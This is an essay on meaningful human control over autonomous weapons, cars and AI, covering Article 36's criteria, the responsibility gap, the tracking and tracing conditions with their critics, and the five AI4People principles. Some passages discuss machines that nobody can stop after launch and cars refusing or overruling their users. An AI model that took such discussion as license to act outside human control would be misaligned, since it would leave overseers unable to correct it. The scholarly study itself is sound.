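# Meaningful human control over high-risk AI, and the principles of Floridi et al. (2018)

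## Where the demand for human control came from

Meaningful human control is a standard for using machines that can act on their own. It requires that people can steer what a system does and can fairly be held responsible for the results. Sitting beside the machine or pressing a button is not enough. Campaigners first proposed the standard for weapons in 2013, and ethicists have since extended it to cars, medicine and software. Many ethicists now hold that people may use an AI system capable of grave harm only if they keep this kind of control over it.

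While the idea was spreading, *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) set out five general principles for AI: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability (roughly, that people can understand a system and know who answers for it). The paper does not use the phrase "meaningful human control" and has no category of "high-risk" systems, so anyone who cites it in support of the demand for such control has to argue for the connection.

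### What it means for a machine to act alone

The word "autonomy" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In philosophy, it means a person's capacity to set her own standards and choose her own goals, which is part of what makes her responsible for her conduct. In its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018), the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies held that only human beings have autonomy in this sense, and called it "somewhat of a misnomer" to apply the term to artefacts.

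Machine autonomy is a weaker notion than personal autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes it as a matter of degree, relative to human control. A robot vacuum cleaner that navigates around furniture has some machine autonomy, even though it doesn't choose its own purpose. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), distinguishes autonomous machines from automatic ones. An automatic machine, such as a robot arm painting a car, follows a fixed sequence in a structured setting, while an autonomous machine works in open surroundings and adjusts its movements to what its sensors detect.

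The definition of "autonomous" determines which weapons the debate covers. The UK Ministry of Defence reserved the term for weapons "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", which leans toward the personal sense. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), object that no existing or foreseeable weapon has such understanding, so this definition postpones the discussion indefinitely. The US Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Several weapons already in service meet this definition, including Israel's Harpy NG, which can fly over an area for up to nine hours in search of enemy radar to destroy. The definition also covers defensive systems that few people find troubling, so it identifies where the ethical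 questions arise but doesn't answer them.

Engineers and soldiers describe a person's role in an automated system in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which the system senses, decides and acts. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each action. A banking app, for example, prepares a payment but sends it only after the customer confirms. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as a driver does with cruise control. With a human *out* of the loop, no one approves the system's actions or watches to step in. An airbag, for example, inflates before the driver could approve or stop it.

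Airbags deploy without human control and nobody campaigns against them, so being out of the loop cannot be wrong in itself. A person in the loop, meanwhile, may have little real control. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, recommends a response to an operator, who has to decide almost instantly for the interception to work. The American C-RAM, which fires at incoming rockets and mortar shells, leaves its operator about half a second to override it. The military analyst Peter W. Singer, whom Human Rights Watch cites on this point, adds that few operators are willing to challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgement. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking automation bias. Singer's remark is an expert's impression, not a measurement, but Human Rights Watch took the problem seriously enough to count a weapon with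 a person on the loop as "fully autonomous" if the supervision was so limited that the person was in effect out of the loop.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible. Matthias introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004) for machines that learn. Such a machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do, and it seems unjust to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor prevent.

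Matthias took his examples from civilian life. In one, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. She misses a meeting, and her company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. In another, a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images sometimes raises a false alarm. Matthias rejected the obvious remedy of having a human expert check every diagnosis, because the program exists for places where no expert is available. He also thought it unrealistic to give up such machines.

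The worry about responsibility is thus nine years older than the phrase "meaningful human control". The person who named the worry did not conclude that people must stay in control, but critics of autonomous weapons reached that conclusion or one close to it. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that if a robot killed unlawfully, the blame could fall on the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot. It said that holding any of the first three liable would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that punishing a robot would achieve nothing, and it called for a ban on such weapons.

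### A phrase from the weapons debate

Talk of "human control" over weapons was already common before the phrase "meaningful human control" appeared. A group of experts meeting in Berlin in 2010 warned of its loss, and a US defence directive of November 2012 used the words in a definition. Article 36, a British campaign group that works on policy and law to prevent harm from weapons, added "meaningful". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), credits the group with coining the full phrase.

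The demand arose from confusion in British policy. In March 2013 a minister promised parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described it as "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and judged that this would be "entirely legal" if the system assessed the laws of war properly. Article 36's *Killer Robots*, published in April 2013, compared the two statements and argued for a stronger term than "human control". Somebody always sets some of the parameters of a weapon's mission, even when the weapon is fully autonomous, so every weapon is under human control in that weak sense and the minister's promise doesn't exclude any of them.

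Article 36 therefore asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and listed what this requires at a minimum:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners know the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object as a target, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there, both at once and in the longer term.
- **Action.** A human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
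- **Accountability.** The people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcome.

The words "individual attacks" matter as much as the list. One attack may include several target objects, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each require fresh thought about target, context and effects. Two years later, Article 36 wrote more bluntly in a briefing for members of parliament that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

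The list is incomplete as a definition, and the group said it might need additions. The third item is the weakest. It requires people to answer for the outcome but doesn't specify when that would be fair, which was the difficulty in Matthias's cases. An operator with half a second to decide could satisfy a rule that assigns blame to operators, whether or not the operator deserved it.

The idea of meaningful human control spread quickly. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Article 36 helped to found, began in April 2013. The next month Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, told the Human Rights Council that human beings should "retain meaningful control over weapons of war". IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported that Britain alone among 26 nations thought existing law sufficient. Human Rights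 Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that in November 117 states parties to the Convention on Conventional Weapons agreed to hold a meeting of experts on the subject. At that meeting, in May 2014, many states welcomed meaningful human control as a basis for discussion, while others thought it needed more work.

Amoroso and Tamburrini give three reasons why the term "meaningful human control" succeeded with diplomats. Anyone can understand it without technical training. It is ambiguous enough that governments with different positions can all endorse it. It also lets negotiators stop arguing about where automation ends and autonomy begins, and ask instead how much control people ought to have over weapons of any kind.

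The ambiguity also caused problems. By 2014, UNIDIR observed, people were using the phrase without saying what humans were supposed to control. Control over a weapon system can require much less than control over each attack. Some held that a reliable and predictable design was control enough, with nobody in the loop for any particular strike. UNIDIR did not think a precise definition was essential, since the laws of war already rely on undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". That is a fair argument for a treaty, because states can settle the meaning of its terms over time, but it is less helpful to an engineer who has to decide this year whether a design is acceptable.

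The phrase is still used in diplomacy. The International Committee of the Red Cross put it in the title of a statement on 18 November 2026 (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). That same month, a UN conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because of American and Russian opposition, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

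### From weapons to cars, medicine and software

Philosophers worked on the missing definition and, in doing so, extended the idea beyond the military. Three texts from 2018 show this change.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) published the first, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, on 28 February. They noted that the concept had until then come up almost only in discussions of a weapons ban, and that neither policy-makers nor designers had a detailed theory of it. They developed one from philosophical work on free will and moral responsibility. In outline, a system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons (tracking), and its outcomes must be traceable to at least one person who properly understands the system and their own responsibility (tracing).

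Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widened the scope because, they argued, control and accountability matter wherever basic rights such as life and physical integrity are at stake. Road accidents, medical care and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. If that is right, it would be odd to demand control over a drone and have no view about a driverless lorry. However, they worked out only the self-driving car in detail and used medicine mainly as a comparison, so in 2018 the extension was more a research programme than a finished result.

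Nine days later, on 9 March, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies adopted its statement, with van den Hoven as rapporteur. The group described a broad consensus in the debates on weapons and driverless vehicles that meaningful human control is essential for moral responsibility. It also discussed trading programs and chatbots. The group wrote that a majority of the states in the weapons talks had endorsed the principle. Amoroso and Tamburrini are more guarded. They write that some states explicitly backed a requirement and most others stressed the importance of the issue, but that the states did not agree on what would make control meaningful.

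The paper by Floridi and colleagues followed on 26 November. It reports the work of AI4People, an initiative launched in February 2018 to recommend policies for a "good AI society" in Europe. The initiative's committee compared six existing documents containing 47 principles in total, and condensed these principles into five. One of the six documents was the European Group's statement.

The five principles can thus be traced back to the weapons debate, but the phrase "meaningful human control" was lost along the way. A likely reason is that the committee compared the lists of principles in its six documents, and the European statement uses the phrase in the discussion before its list but not in the list itself. Floridi and colleagues do use the older vocabulary of the loop. They warn that people who delegate the wrong tasks to machines may lose the ability to monitor them ("on the loop")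 and to prevent or repair the resulting harm ("post loop"). This concern is close to that of the campaigners, but Floridi and colleagues offer no test of when control is good enough.

These three texts, published within nine months, are to some extent a single line of thought, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be. Van den Hoven co-wrote the philosophical account and was rapporteur for the European statement, and the November paper drew on that statement.

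The demand for meaningful human control now extends beyond the setting where it began, and three questions need answers. The first is what such control consists of when it must apply in hospitals as well as on battlefields. The second is whether high-risk AI, meaning systems whose failure or misuse could seriously harm life, safety or basic rights, requires it, and whether the five principles give any reason to think so. The third is what follows for security actions that a machine selects and starts without anyone approving the particular action, such as cutting off a network under attack or striking a target.

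## What makes human control meaningful

A standard that covers hospitals as well as battlefields must do more than list what a weapons operator has to know. Much of the later work, including much of the criticism, starts from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions, tracking and tracing.

### Why presence and influence fall short

A person in the loop may have no influence over the parts of a process that matter most morally. Or she may have influence but too little information, or too few options, to use it well, like an operator who presses a button when a computer prompts her.

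Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that meaningful control requires more than a person's presence, and more than a deliberate act that makes a real difference to the outcome. Someone can cause an outcome on purpose without being able to respond properly to the situation, or without understanding what the machine can do. Suppose a driver switches on a car's automatic mode, believing it can handle any road. If the car then crashes, her choice was one of the causes, but she didn't control what happened in any useful sense.

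The law makes a similar distinction. Under strict liability, a person may owe compensation simply because she caused the damage. Criminal guilt usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a government names a responsible person in advance, but she lacks the knowledge or capacity, prosecutors may therefore struggle to convict her.

### Guidance control

Compatibilists think people can be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, such as genes or upbringing, if the causes are of the right kind. Some other philosophers think nobody is responsible for such actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism because it bases responsibility on the process that produced an action, and a process that runs partly through a machine might still qualify. If responsibility instead required a special human power to escape causation, handing any decision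 to a machine would seem to end responsibility for it.

The theory they chose comes from *Responsibility and Control* (1998) by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. According to this theory, a person is responsible for an action only if she has *guidance control* over it. Guidance control has two parts.

The process that leads to the action must be responsive to reasons, meaning that in a fairly broad range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to act, or not to act, and behave accordingly. For example, a man with agoraphobia sees somebody in the street who needs help. He knows he ought to go out, and he could do so without serious risk, but his phobia makes it extremely hard. He lacks guidance control because he can't act on the reason he recognises. Powerful drugs and some brain injuries can have the same effect.

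The process must also be the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza hold that she makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, which means believing, on the basis of evidence, that her choices affect the world and that other people may react to her because of those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this condition, because she chose to rely on chance and can't blame the coin. A victim of brainwashing doesn't meet it, because even if his behaviour responds to reasons, they are somebody else's.

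Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both parts, responsiveness to reasons and ownership, from a single mind to a machine and the people around it. They treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, much as some philosophers of mind count tools as part of a person's thinking. This is easier to accept for responsiveness, because testers can check from outside whether a process responds to reasons, whatever its parts are. Ownership is harder to extend because hundreds of people may have contributed to a modern system, and each may understand only a piece of it.

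### Tracking

To make responsiveness precise, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Nozick wanted to explain why a true and well-supported belief can still fall short of knowledge. For example, a tennis fan leaves the room while Federer is about to beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster shows last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The fan comes back, sees Federer serve for the match, switches off the television and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. Later the rain clears and Federer does win. The fan's belief is true, and he had good grounds for it, but it isn't knowledge.

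On Nozick's theory, a person knows that P only if four things hold:

1. P is true.
2. The person believes P.
3. If P were not the case, the person would not believe P.
4. If P were the case, the person would believe P.

The tennis fan fails the third condition, because he would have believed in Federer's victory even if Federer had lost. For a machine that supplies people with information, the third and fourth conditions become a pair of tests:

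- If P were not the case, the system would not register P.
- If P were the case, the system would register P.

In the military example, P stands for "there are children at the target".

Both tests concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a run of correct answers can't establish that a system passes them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new photographs correctly, but only because most of the wolf photographs happened to have snow in the background and the husky photographs did not. The classifier had learned to detect snow. Let P be "this animal is a wolf". The classifier would register a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it fails the first test. It would presumably register a wolf on grass as a husky, so it fails the second as well.

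To check for tracking, people therefore have to vary the circumstances on purpose and include combinations that rarely occur in the training data. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that probabilistic systems can pass, and that people will have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. They don't give a number, and there is no reason to expect the same one to suit both a hospital and a motorway.

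To track, a system must register the facts, and its behaviour must also respond to the human moral reasons that bear on those facts, so that if the reasons were different, the behaviour would be too. A care robot that detected a patient's distress without error but carried on with its task would pass Nozick's tests and still fail to track, because the distress is a reason to stop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that the required sensitivity depends on the setting, so a robot in health care should respond more to signs of distress than one in a shop.

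The "system" here includes the operators, the rules and the physical surroundings as well as the machine, so meeting this demand doesn't require a machine that understands morality. If a self-driving car can't deal safely with cyclists, engineers could improve its software, or a city could give such cars separate lanes to keep them away from cyclists. Either measure would bring the whole traffic system closer to tracking the reason not to injure people.

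### Tracing

Ownership becomes *tracing*, an idea that nearly all theorists of responsibility already use. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be too impaired to control the car, but people still hold him responsible because he was sober when he chose to drink and knew he would be driving. His responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. The same reasoning would clear him if somebody had secretly drugged his tea or tampered with his brakes, because responsibility would then trace back to that person.

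Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the reasoning from the drunk driver, a case of one man at two moments, to automated systems that involve many people and several machines. Their example is the collision-avoidance systems on modern aircraft. When two planes come dangerously close, these systems coordinate with each other and steer the planes apart. Pilots defer to the systems by default in split-second emergencies but can override them, for instance when the other pilot has obviously done so.

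Suppose the system won't let a pilot do what she must to avoid a collision. At that moment she is as helpless as the drunk driver. But she had an earlier duty to check, or have others check, that her cockpit would let her do her job. If she could have done so and didn't, responsibility traces back to that omission.

If the pilot did check, but an engineer, mechanic or inspector failed in their duty, that person is responsible. No pilot can inspect everything, so she has to rely on them. This reliance also gives designers a duty to build the system so that its users can find out, without undue difficulty, whether it will let them do what they ought to do.

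The resulting condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may justifiably blame her for those effects.

The same person must meet both demands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The organisation has the necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility, but tracing fails because no one person has both. A carmaker could create the same split by making a poorly informed driver responsible for a system whose weaknesses only the company understands.

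The phrase "in a position to understand" prevents a commander from escaping responsibility by not reading the manual. Taken literally, it also allows a system to pass even if nobody actually understands it. Elsewhere, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are stricter, writing that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if commanders don't perceive its actions as their own, whatever their legal duties. The stricter reading suits their purpose better, because they want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent an accident, as well as to identify who is to blame after one.

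Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks how much that person must understand, using the case of Herbert, a recruitment manager who screens applicants with software. The software is officially accredited, so Herbert has good grounds to trust it, but it is biased against Black women and he can't see how it reaches its recommendations. He follows its recommendation to reject an applicant named April. Kozlovski argues that Herbert isn't to blame for the discrimination, can't explain it, and didn't express his own values through it.

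One remedy is to make such software's decisions explainable. Kozlovski connects this with the principle of explicability in the 2018 paper by Floridi and colleagues, which says people should be able to get a clear explanation of how a system reached its decision. The 2018 paper has no tracing condition, so the connection with tracing is Kozlovski's. Santoni de Sio himself wrote in 2024 that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. Herbert's case suggests why they may not be necessary. Tracing requires one suitable person anywhere in the chain, and whoever accredited the software might have been able to discover the bias without any explanation of individual decisions.

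### What the conditions allow

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept two consequences that may surprise readers who associate control with the person at the controls.

The reasons a system tracks can belong to designers, legislators or other people in the chain rather than to the operator. A self-driving car that obeys the speed limit when its passenger wants to go faster is responding to the reasons of the society that made the traffic rules. By this standard, the passenger's frustration doesn't mean that control has failed.

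A system under meaningful human control may also be used for bad ends. A commander might know that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and use it for an unlawful attack anyway, to gain a military advantage. The weapon does what she deployed it to do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that it satisfies both conditions and that she is plainly guilty. In their view, meaningful human control is necessary for the use of a system to be acceptable, but not sufficient.

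The account is ambiguous about which reasons a system must track. Tracking requires responsiveness to the moral reasons *relevant in the circumstances*, and the presence of civilians is surely a relevant reason not to attack. Yet the commander's weapon meets the tracking condition without responding to that reason, because it responds to the aims of the relevant *person*. Much of the later dispute concerns this ambiguity.

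### Turning the conditions into requirements

The two conditions don't specify what an engineer should build. A *proximity scale* is a step towards specifying this, because it orders reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) describes distant reasons as explaining why a system adopts a strategy, and near reasons as explaining how it carries the strategy out. For example, a driver's intention to turn right is a near reason, her plan to get home safely is more distant, and society's traffic norms are more distant still.

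The scale is useful for dual-mode cars, which can drive themselves for stretches while a human driver supervises. In 2016 a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a lorry that was crossing the road, and the driver died. The car was fully responsive to near reasons, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he had left the driving to the car, and it failed in two ways to respond to a more distant reason, his wish to arrive alive. Its sensors didn't recognise the lorry, and it didn't slow down and pull over when he ignored repeated warnings to take the wheel.

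More automation could therefore have meant *more* human control in this case. A car that stopped safely when its driver stopped paying attention would have served his purposes better than one that waited for him to act. A designer might turn this into a simple rule: follow the nearest reason that doesn't conflict with a more distant one. This rule favours safety and law over the driver's freedom. A designer who gave freedom more weight would need a different rule, because the scale only puts the reasons in order and people still have to decide which reasons take priority.

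Another way to put the conditions into practice is to design systems with four properties. For each property, the table gives one requirement for a self-driving car and one for software that helps employers hire.

| Property | Self-driving car | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| The system has explicit moral as well as technical limits, and stays within them | A digital boundary keeps the car out of places where people have decided it should not drive | The employer states which aims count, such as reducing discrimination |
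| People and machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other | The car and its driver must never each treat the other as the one in charge | Employer, applicants and software use the same meaning of "teamwork" for the job |
| People have the ability and authority that their responsibility requires | A warning comes early enough for the driver to take over | The employer sees the assessments before the selection is over |
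| Records connect the machine's actions to the decisions of people who know they are responsible | The maker logs the design choices that affect safety | An explanation links each score to what the applicant did |

The third property includes an order of priority that designers can check directly. A person's responsibility shouldn't exceed her authority, and her authority shouldn't exceed her ability. An employer who has the final decision on every appointment but merely approves the software's ranking has authority without the ability to use it. All four properties come in degrees. A system that entirely lacks one of them isn't under meaningful human control, but having them all doesn't guarantee that it is.

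Researchers have also tried to measure control. Calvert reports earlier work on automated driving that produces a score for tracing. The method divides the driving system into driver, vehicle and traffic environment, then estimates how far each person connected with the system can exert meaningful control. Engineers can use the score to compare two designs, or one design before and after a change in driver training. Deciding what score is high enough still requires a judgement about acceptable risk.

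Different fields had adapted the concept of meaningful human control in their own ways, and their versions were diverging. Calvert's 2025 paper responds by reviewing defence, automated driving and health care, and proposing common principles and a framework meant for any field. The framework includes people far from the machine, such as regulators and designers, whom some military frameworks leave out. The three fields are at different stages. Surgical robots mostly copy a surgeon's movements under her direct supervision, so for now the hard questions about tracking arise less often in surgery than in driving.

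### Whose reasons count

Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that the talk of plans and intentions in this design work confuses two kinds of reason. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A *motivating* reason is what moves a person to act, such as a belief combined with a desire. If Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain, but the day will be dry, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Because intentions can rest on false beliefs like hers, a system that follows people's intentions will copy their mistakes.

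The argument for tracking normative reasons draws on the theories of responsibility behind the account, which philosophers developed to distinguish people who control their actions from people who don't. A drug addict has motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes the drug will provide it. She lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons to stop. If motivating reasons were enough, she would count as being in control. So if meaningful human control gets its plausibility from these theories, it has to concern normative reasons too. The conclusion depends on that condition, and Veluwenkamp acknowledges that someone could keep to motivating reasons and justify the account in another way.

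If the conclusion is right, the commander's weapon fails the tracking condition, because the unlawfulness of her attack is a normative reason against attacking and the weapon doesn't respond to that reason. This contradicts what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say about the case. Their claim that a controlled system may serve bad ends would need at least some revision.

Veluwenkamp also finds a conflict with some moral theories. Classical utilitarians think that all moral reasons are *agent-neutral*, which means that a reason for one person is equally a reason for everyone. If I should visit my mother because it would produce happiness, that is an agent-neutral reason. If I should visit because she is *my* mother, it isn't. The argument then runs as follows:

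1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, tracking can't play that part, because the operator's reasons are also the designer's reasons.
4. So the account is incompatible with the view that all reasons are agent-neutral.

An account meant for engineers of every moral persuasion shouldn't depend on utilitarianism being false. Veluwenkamp considers three responses, which are to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, to track motivating reasons instead, or to drop the second premise. The last seems best to Veluwenkamp, and it also changes the account least. Tracing already identifies who is responsible, so tracking only needs to make the system behave well. The statements Veluwenkamp cites to support the second premise come from later design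 papers, which makes the premise easier to drop.

Kozlovski doubts that a system should track normative reasons alone. A car may rightly refuse to help its owner run over a neighbour's flower bed. But suppose a gambling addict tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it still seems wrong for the car to overrule him. A defender of Veluwenkamp could reply that the man's right to run his own life is itself a normative reason for the car to obey. That reply preserves the theory, but designers must still work out how much weight to give that right.

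Even a perfect list of reasons may not settle what to do. Kozlovski calls this *underdetermination* and takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone has to choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that people resolve such choices by committing to one option, and thereby shape who they are. If that is right, software that always returns a single best answer may be making a choice that belongs to the person.

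Kozlovski finds that normative reasons, moral limits on a system's operation, and the proximity scale all fail to deal with this problem, and leaves the solution to future work. The gap matters most for systems that advise people on medical treatment or careers, and less for collision avoidance, where the reasons usually favor one action.

### Whether the phrase means too many things

A more basic complaint is that nobody can say what "meaningful human control" refers to. "Meaningful" might describe the control, or it might mean that suitable people should have it, such as trained radiologists for software that reads X-rays. It might even refer to meaningful activities, such as judging beauty, that people may want to keep for themselves. The "human" could be a designer, an operator, a government or somebody the system affects. The control could apply to a system's training data, its inputs,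 its outputs or the places where people use it.

Some of these readings point to real losses. Before moving at a junction, a cyclist often makes eye contact with a driver. She can't do this with a driverless car, so she has less control over her own safety. Because she neither designed the car nor operates it, an account that considers only designers and users could overlook her.

Veluwenkamp offers a way to limit the confusion. Because the phrase is a term of art, people can judge a definition by whether it solves the problem that led to the term. For Veluwenkamp that problem is responsibility gaps (though whether such gaps exist is disputed), and a good definition gives the right people control and lets us know who they are. This is a sensible test, but it assumes that there was only one problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list three objections to autonomous weapons: that the machines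 will make unlawful mistakes, that it is wrong in principle to let them decide over life and death, and that nobody may be responsible. A definition built for responsibility alone would leave out the other two. Tracking addresses the objection about unlawful mistakes, but neither condition clearly addresses the objection in principle.

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, still found no universally accepted definition of meaningful human control, and they report that the United States has criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood (2026) thinks this is probably because some states considered the older phrase too political, and argues that the ideas behind it survive. Under the group's 2025 draft, a weapon's effects should be predictable, reliable, traceable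 and explainable to those responsible for its use, which is close to what tracing requires.

### Machines that nobody can stop

Neither condition explicitly requires a stop button, so it seems a machine could be under meaningful human control even if nobody could intervene once it had started. For many people, this would defeat the purpose of the standard.

Wood makes the opposite objection, that tracking demands too much. A thermostat can't respond to moral reasons, but it can still be under someone's control. If I forget to turn up the heating before a visit from a colleague who falls ill in the cold, the thermostat is still under my control and the fault is mine. Similarly, a man who fires a gun blindly into the air controls his weapon, but with criminal negligence.

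Defenders of tracking have an answer to both cases. The system they have in mind includes the person, so the man and the gun together fail to respond to the danger to bystanders. This failure does not excuse the man, just as the drunk driver who has lost control of his car is still responsible, because he is to blame for losing it. Wood is right that in ordinary speech we would say the man controls his gun, but the word "meaningful" is there to distinguish that kind of control from a better one.

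Wood proposes that people can exercise control in advance by limiting where a system operates, for how long, and what it may act on. Wood calls a system "will-extending" when it carries out its users' intentions within such limits, and contrasts it with a "will-offloading" system. On this view, a machine that nobody can recall after launch may still be under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a controller doesn't have to be close to the action in space or time.

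Tracking requires a system to behave differently if the relevant reasons are different, and reasons can change after a machine has started. An airbag inflates so quickly that no new reason could arise in the meantime, so nobody needs to be able to stop it. But while a weapon searches for targets for nine hours, a ceasefire may begin or civilians may arrive. If the weapon can't detect the change and nobody can pass it on, it no longer tracks the relevant reasons. A machine that can't be stopped can therefore meet the tracking condition only if the limits set in advance are tight enough, or its running time is short enough, that the reasons for starting it will still hold when it acts.

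Tracing adds a further check because it requires people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. They might do so before launch by refusing to use the machine in a place they can't predict, but this works only if they know how the machine will behave. Wood therefore excludes systems that keep learning while in use, arguing that people must keep ultimate control over the program. Matthias was concerned about these same systems, and limits set in advance offer the least assurance for them.

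## The five principles of 2018

The five principles came from AI4People, a policy project run by Atomium-EISMD, a European institute for science, media and democracy. The philosopher Luciano Floridi of the University of Oxford chaired the project's scientific committee of twelve experts. Most of them were academics, but the authors also included people from IBM Research and from Digital Europe, a trade association for technology companies.

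The committee wanted Europe to avoid overusing or misusing AI, but also to avoid underusing it because of fear or clumsy regulation. Floridi and colleagues mention the public backlash against genetically modified crops when discussing underuse. They bring up human control in the same discussion of risks, calling for a balance between using AI ambitiously and staying in control of its effects. This is weaker than a ban on using dangerous systems without such control.

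### Six documents, 47 principles

Instead of writing new principles from scratch, the committee compared six existing sets:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference in January 2017 linked to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI, which followed a forum at the University of Montreal in November 2017
- the general principles in the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design* (December 2017), to which 250 people contributed through the engineering association IEEE
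- the March 2018 statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies
- five principles for an AI code, from a House of Lords committee in April 2018
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups

The total of 47 depends on which principles are counted. Floridi and Cowls (2019) explain in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* that they left out the five of the 23 Asilomar principles that deal with research practice, and counted only three of the Partnership's eight tenets because the others concern the organisation's own aims.

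Floridi et al. chose documents that were less than three years old, concerned AI's effect on society as a whole, and came from reputable bodies with varied membership and at least national scope. The second criterion excluded documents about a single sector, such as weapons, which helps explain why so little of the weapons debate's language appears in the five principles.

The committee then compared the 47 principles with the four that dominate bioethics, the ethics of medicine and the life sciences. There, beneficence means doing good for the patient, non-maleficence means doing no harm, autonomy means the patient's right to accept or refuse treatment, and justice mostly concerns who gets scarce treatments. Floridi and colleagues found that these four covered most of the content of the six documents, and added explicability to cover the rest.

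### What each principle asks for

Floridi and colleagues define the principles mainly by collecting statements from the six documents, so developers and users have to work out for themselves much of what the principles require in practice.

*Beneficence* means that AI should promote well-being, preserve human dignity and sustain the planet. The documents differ on who should benefit. The Montreal Declaration includes all sentient creatures, while the House of Lords committee refers to humanity. For a developer, this means a harmless product isn't necessarily a good one. The paper therefore recommends that the EU fund AI that is "socially preferable (not merely acceptable)".

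*Non-maleficence* covers privacy, security and caution about how capable AI should become. Privacy is a separate principle in five of the six documents. Some also warn of an AI arms race, or ask that systems work "within secure constraints". Floridi and colleagues note that these warnings leave it unclear whether people or the technology must avoid doing harm, "Frankenstein or his monster". They answer that people should prevent both intentional harm and harm from unpredictable machine behaviour. A developer therefore has to plan for misuse as well as malfunction, and an organisation that uses the system has to watch for unintended harm.

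*Autonomy* means that people keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves and which to hand to a machine. They should also be able to take back control of a decision they have handed over, as a pilot can by switching off the autopilot.

*Justice* has three meanings in the paper. AI should help correct past wrongs such as unfair discrimination, its benefits should be shared or at least shareable, and it should not create new harms, for example by weakening social insurance. The European Group's statement adds a warning about biased training data, a specific problem that developers can check for.

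*Explicability* combines intelligibility, which answers the question "how does it work?", with accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?". Other guidelines are more specific. *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* (Ryan and Stahl, 2021) collects the instructions in 91 sets of guidelines. Some tell organisations to explain what data goes into a system, what comes out, what the algorithm does and why they use it. Others tell them to record how the system reaches decisions, so that they can reproduce a decision for an auditor.

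### Patient or doctor?

To show why bioethics needed a fifth principle, Floridi and colleagues ask whether people are the patient who receives AI as a treatment or the doctor who prescribes it. They answer that it depends on the person. A small fraction of humanity designs technology that changes the lives of almost everyone else, and often only experts can understand how it works, if anyone can.

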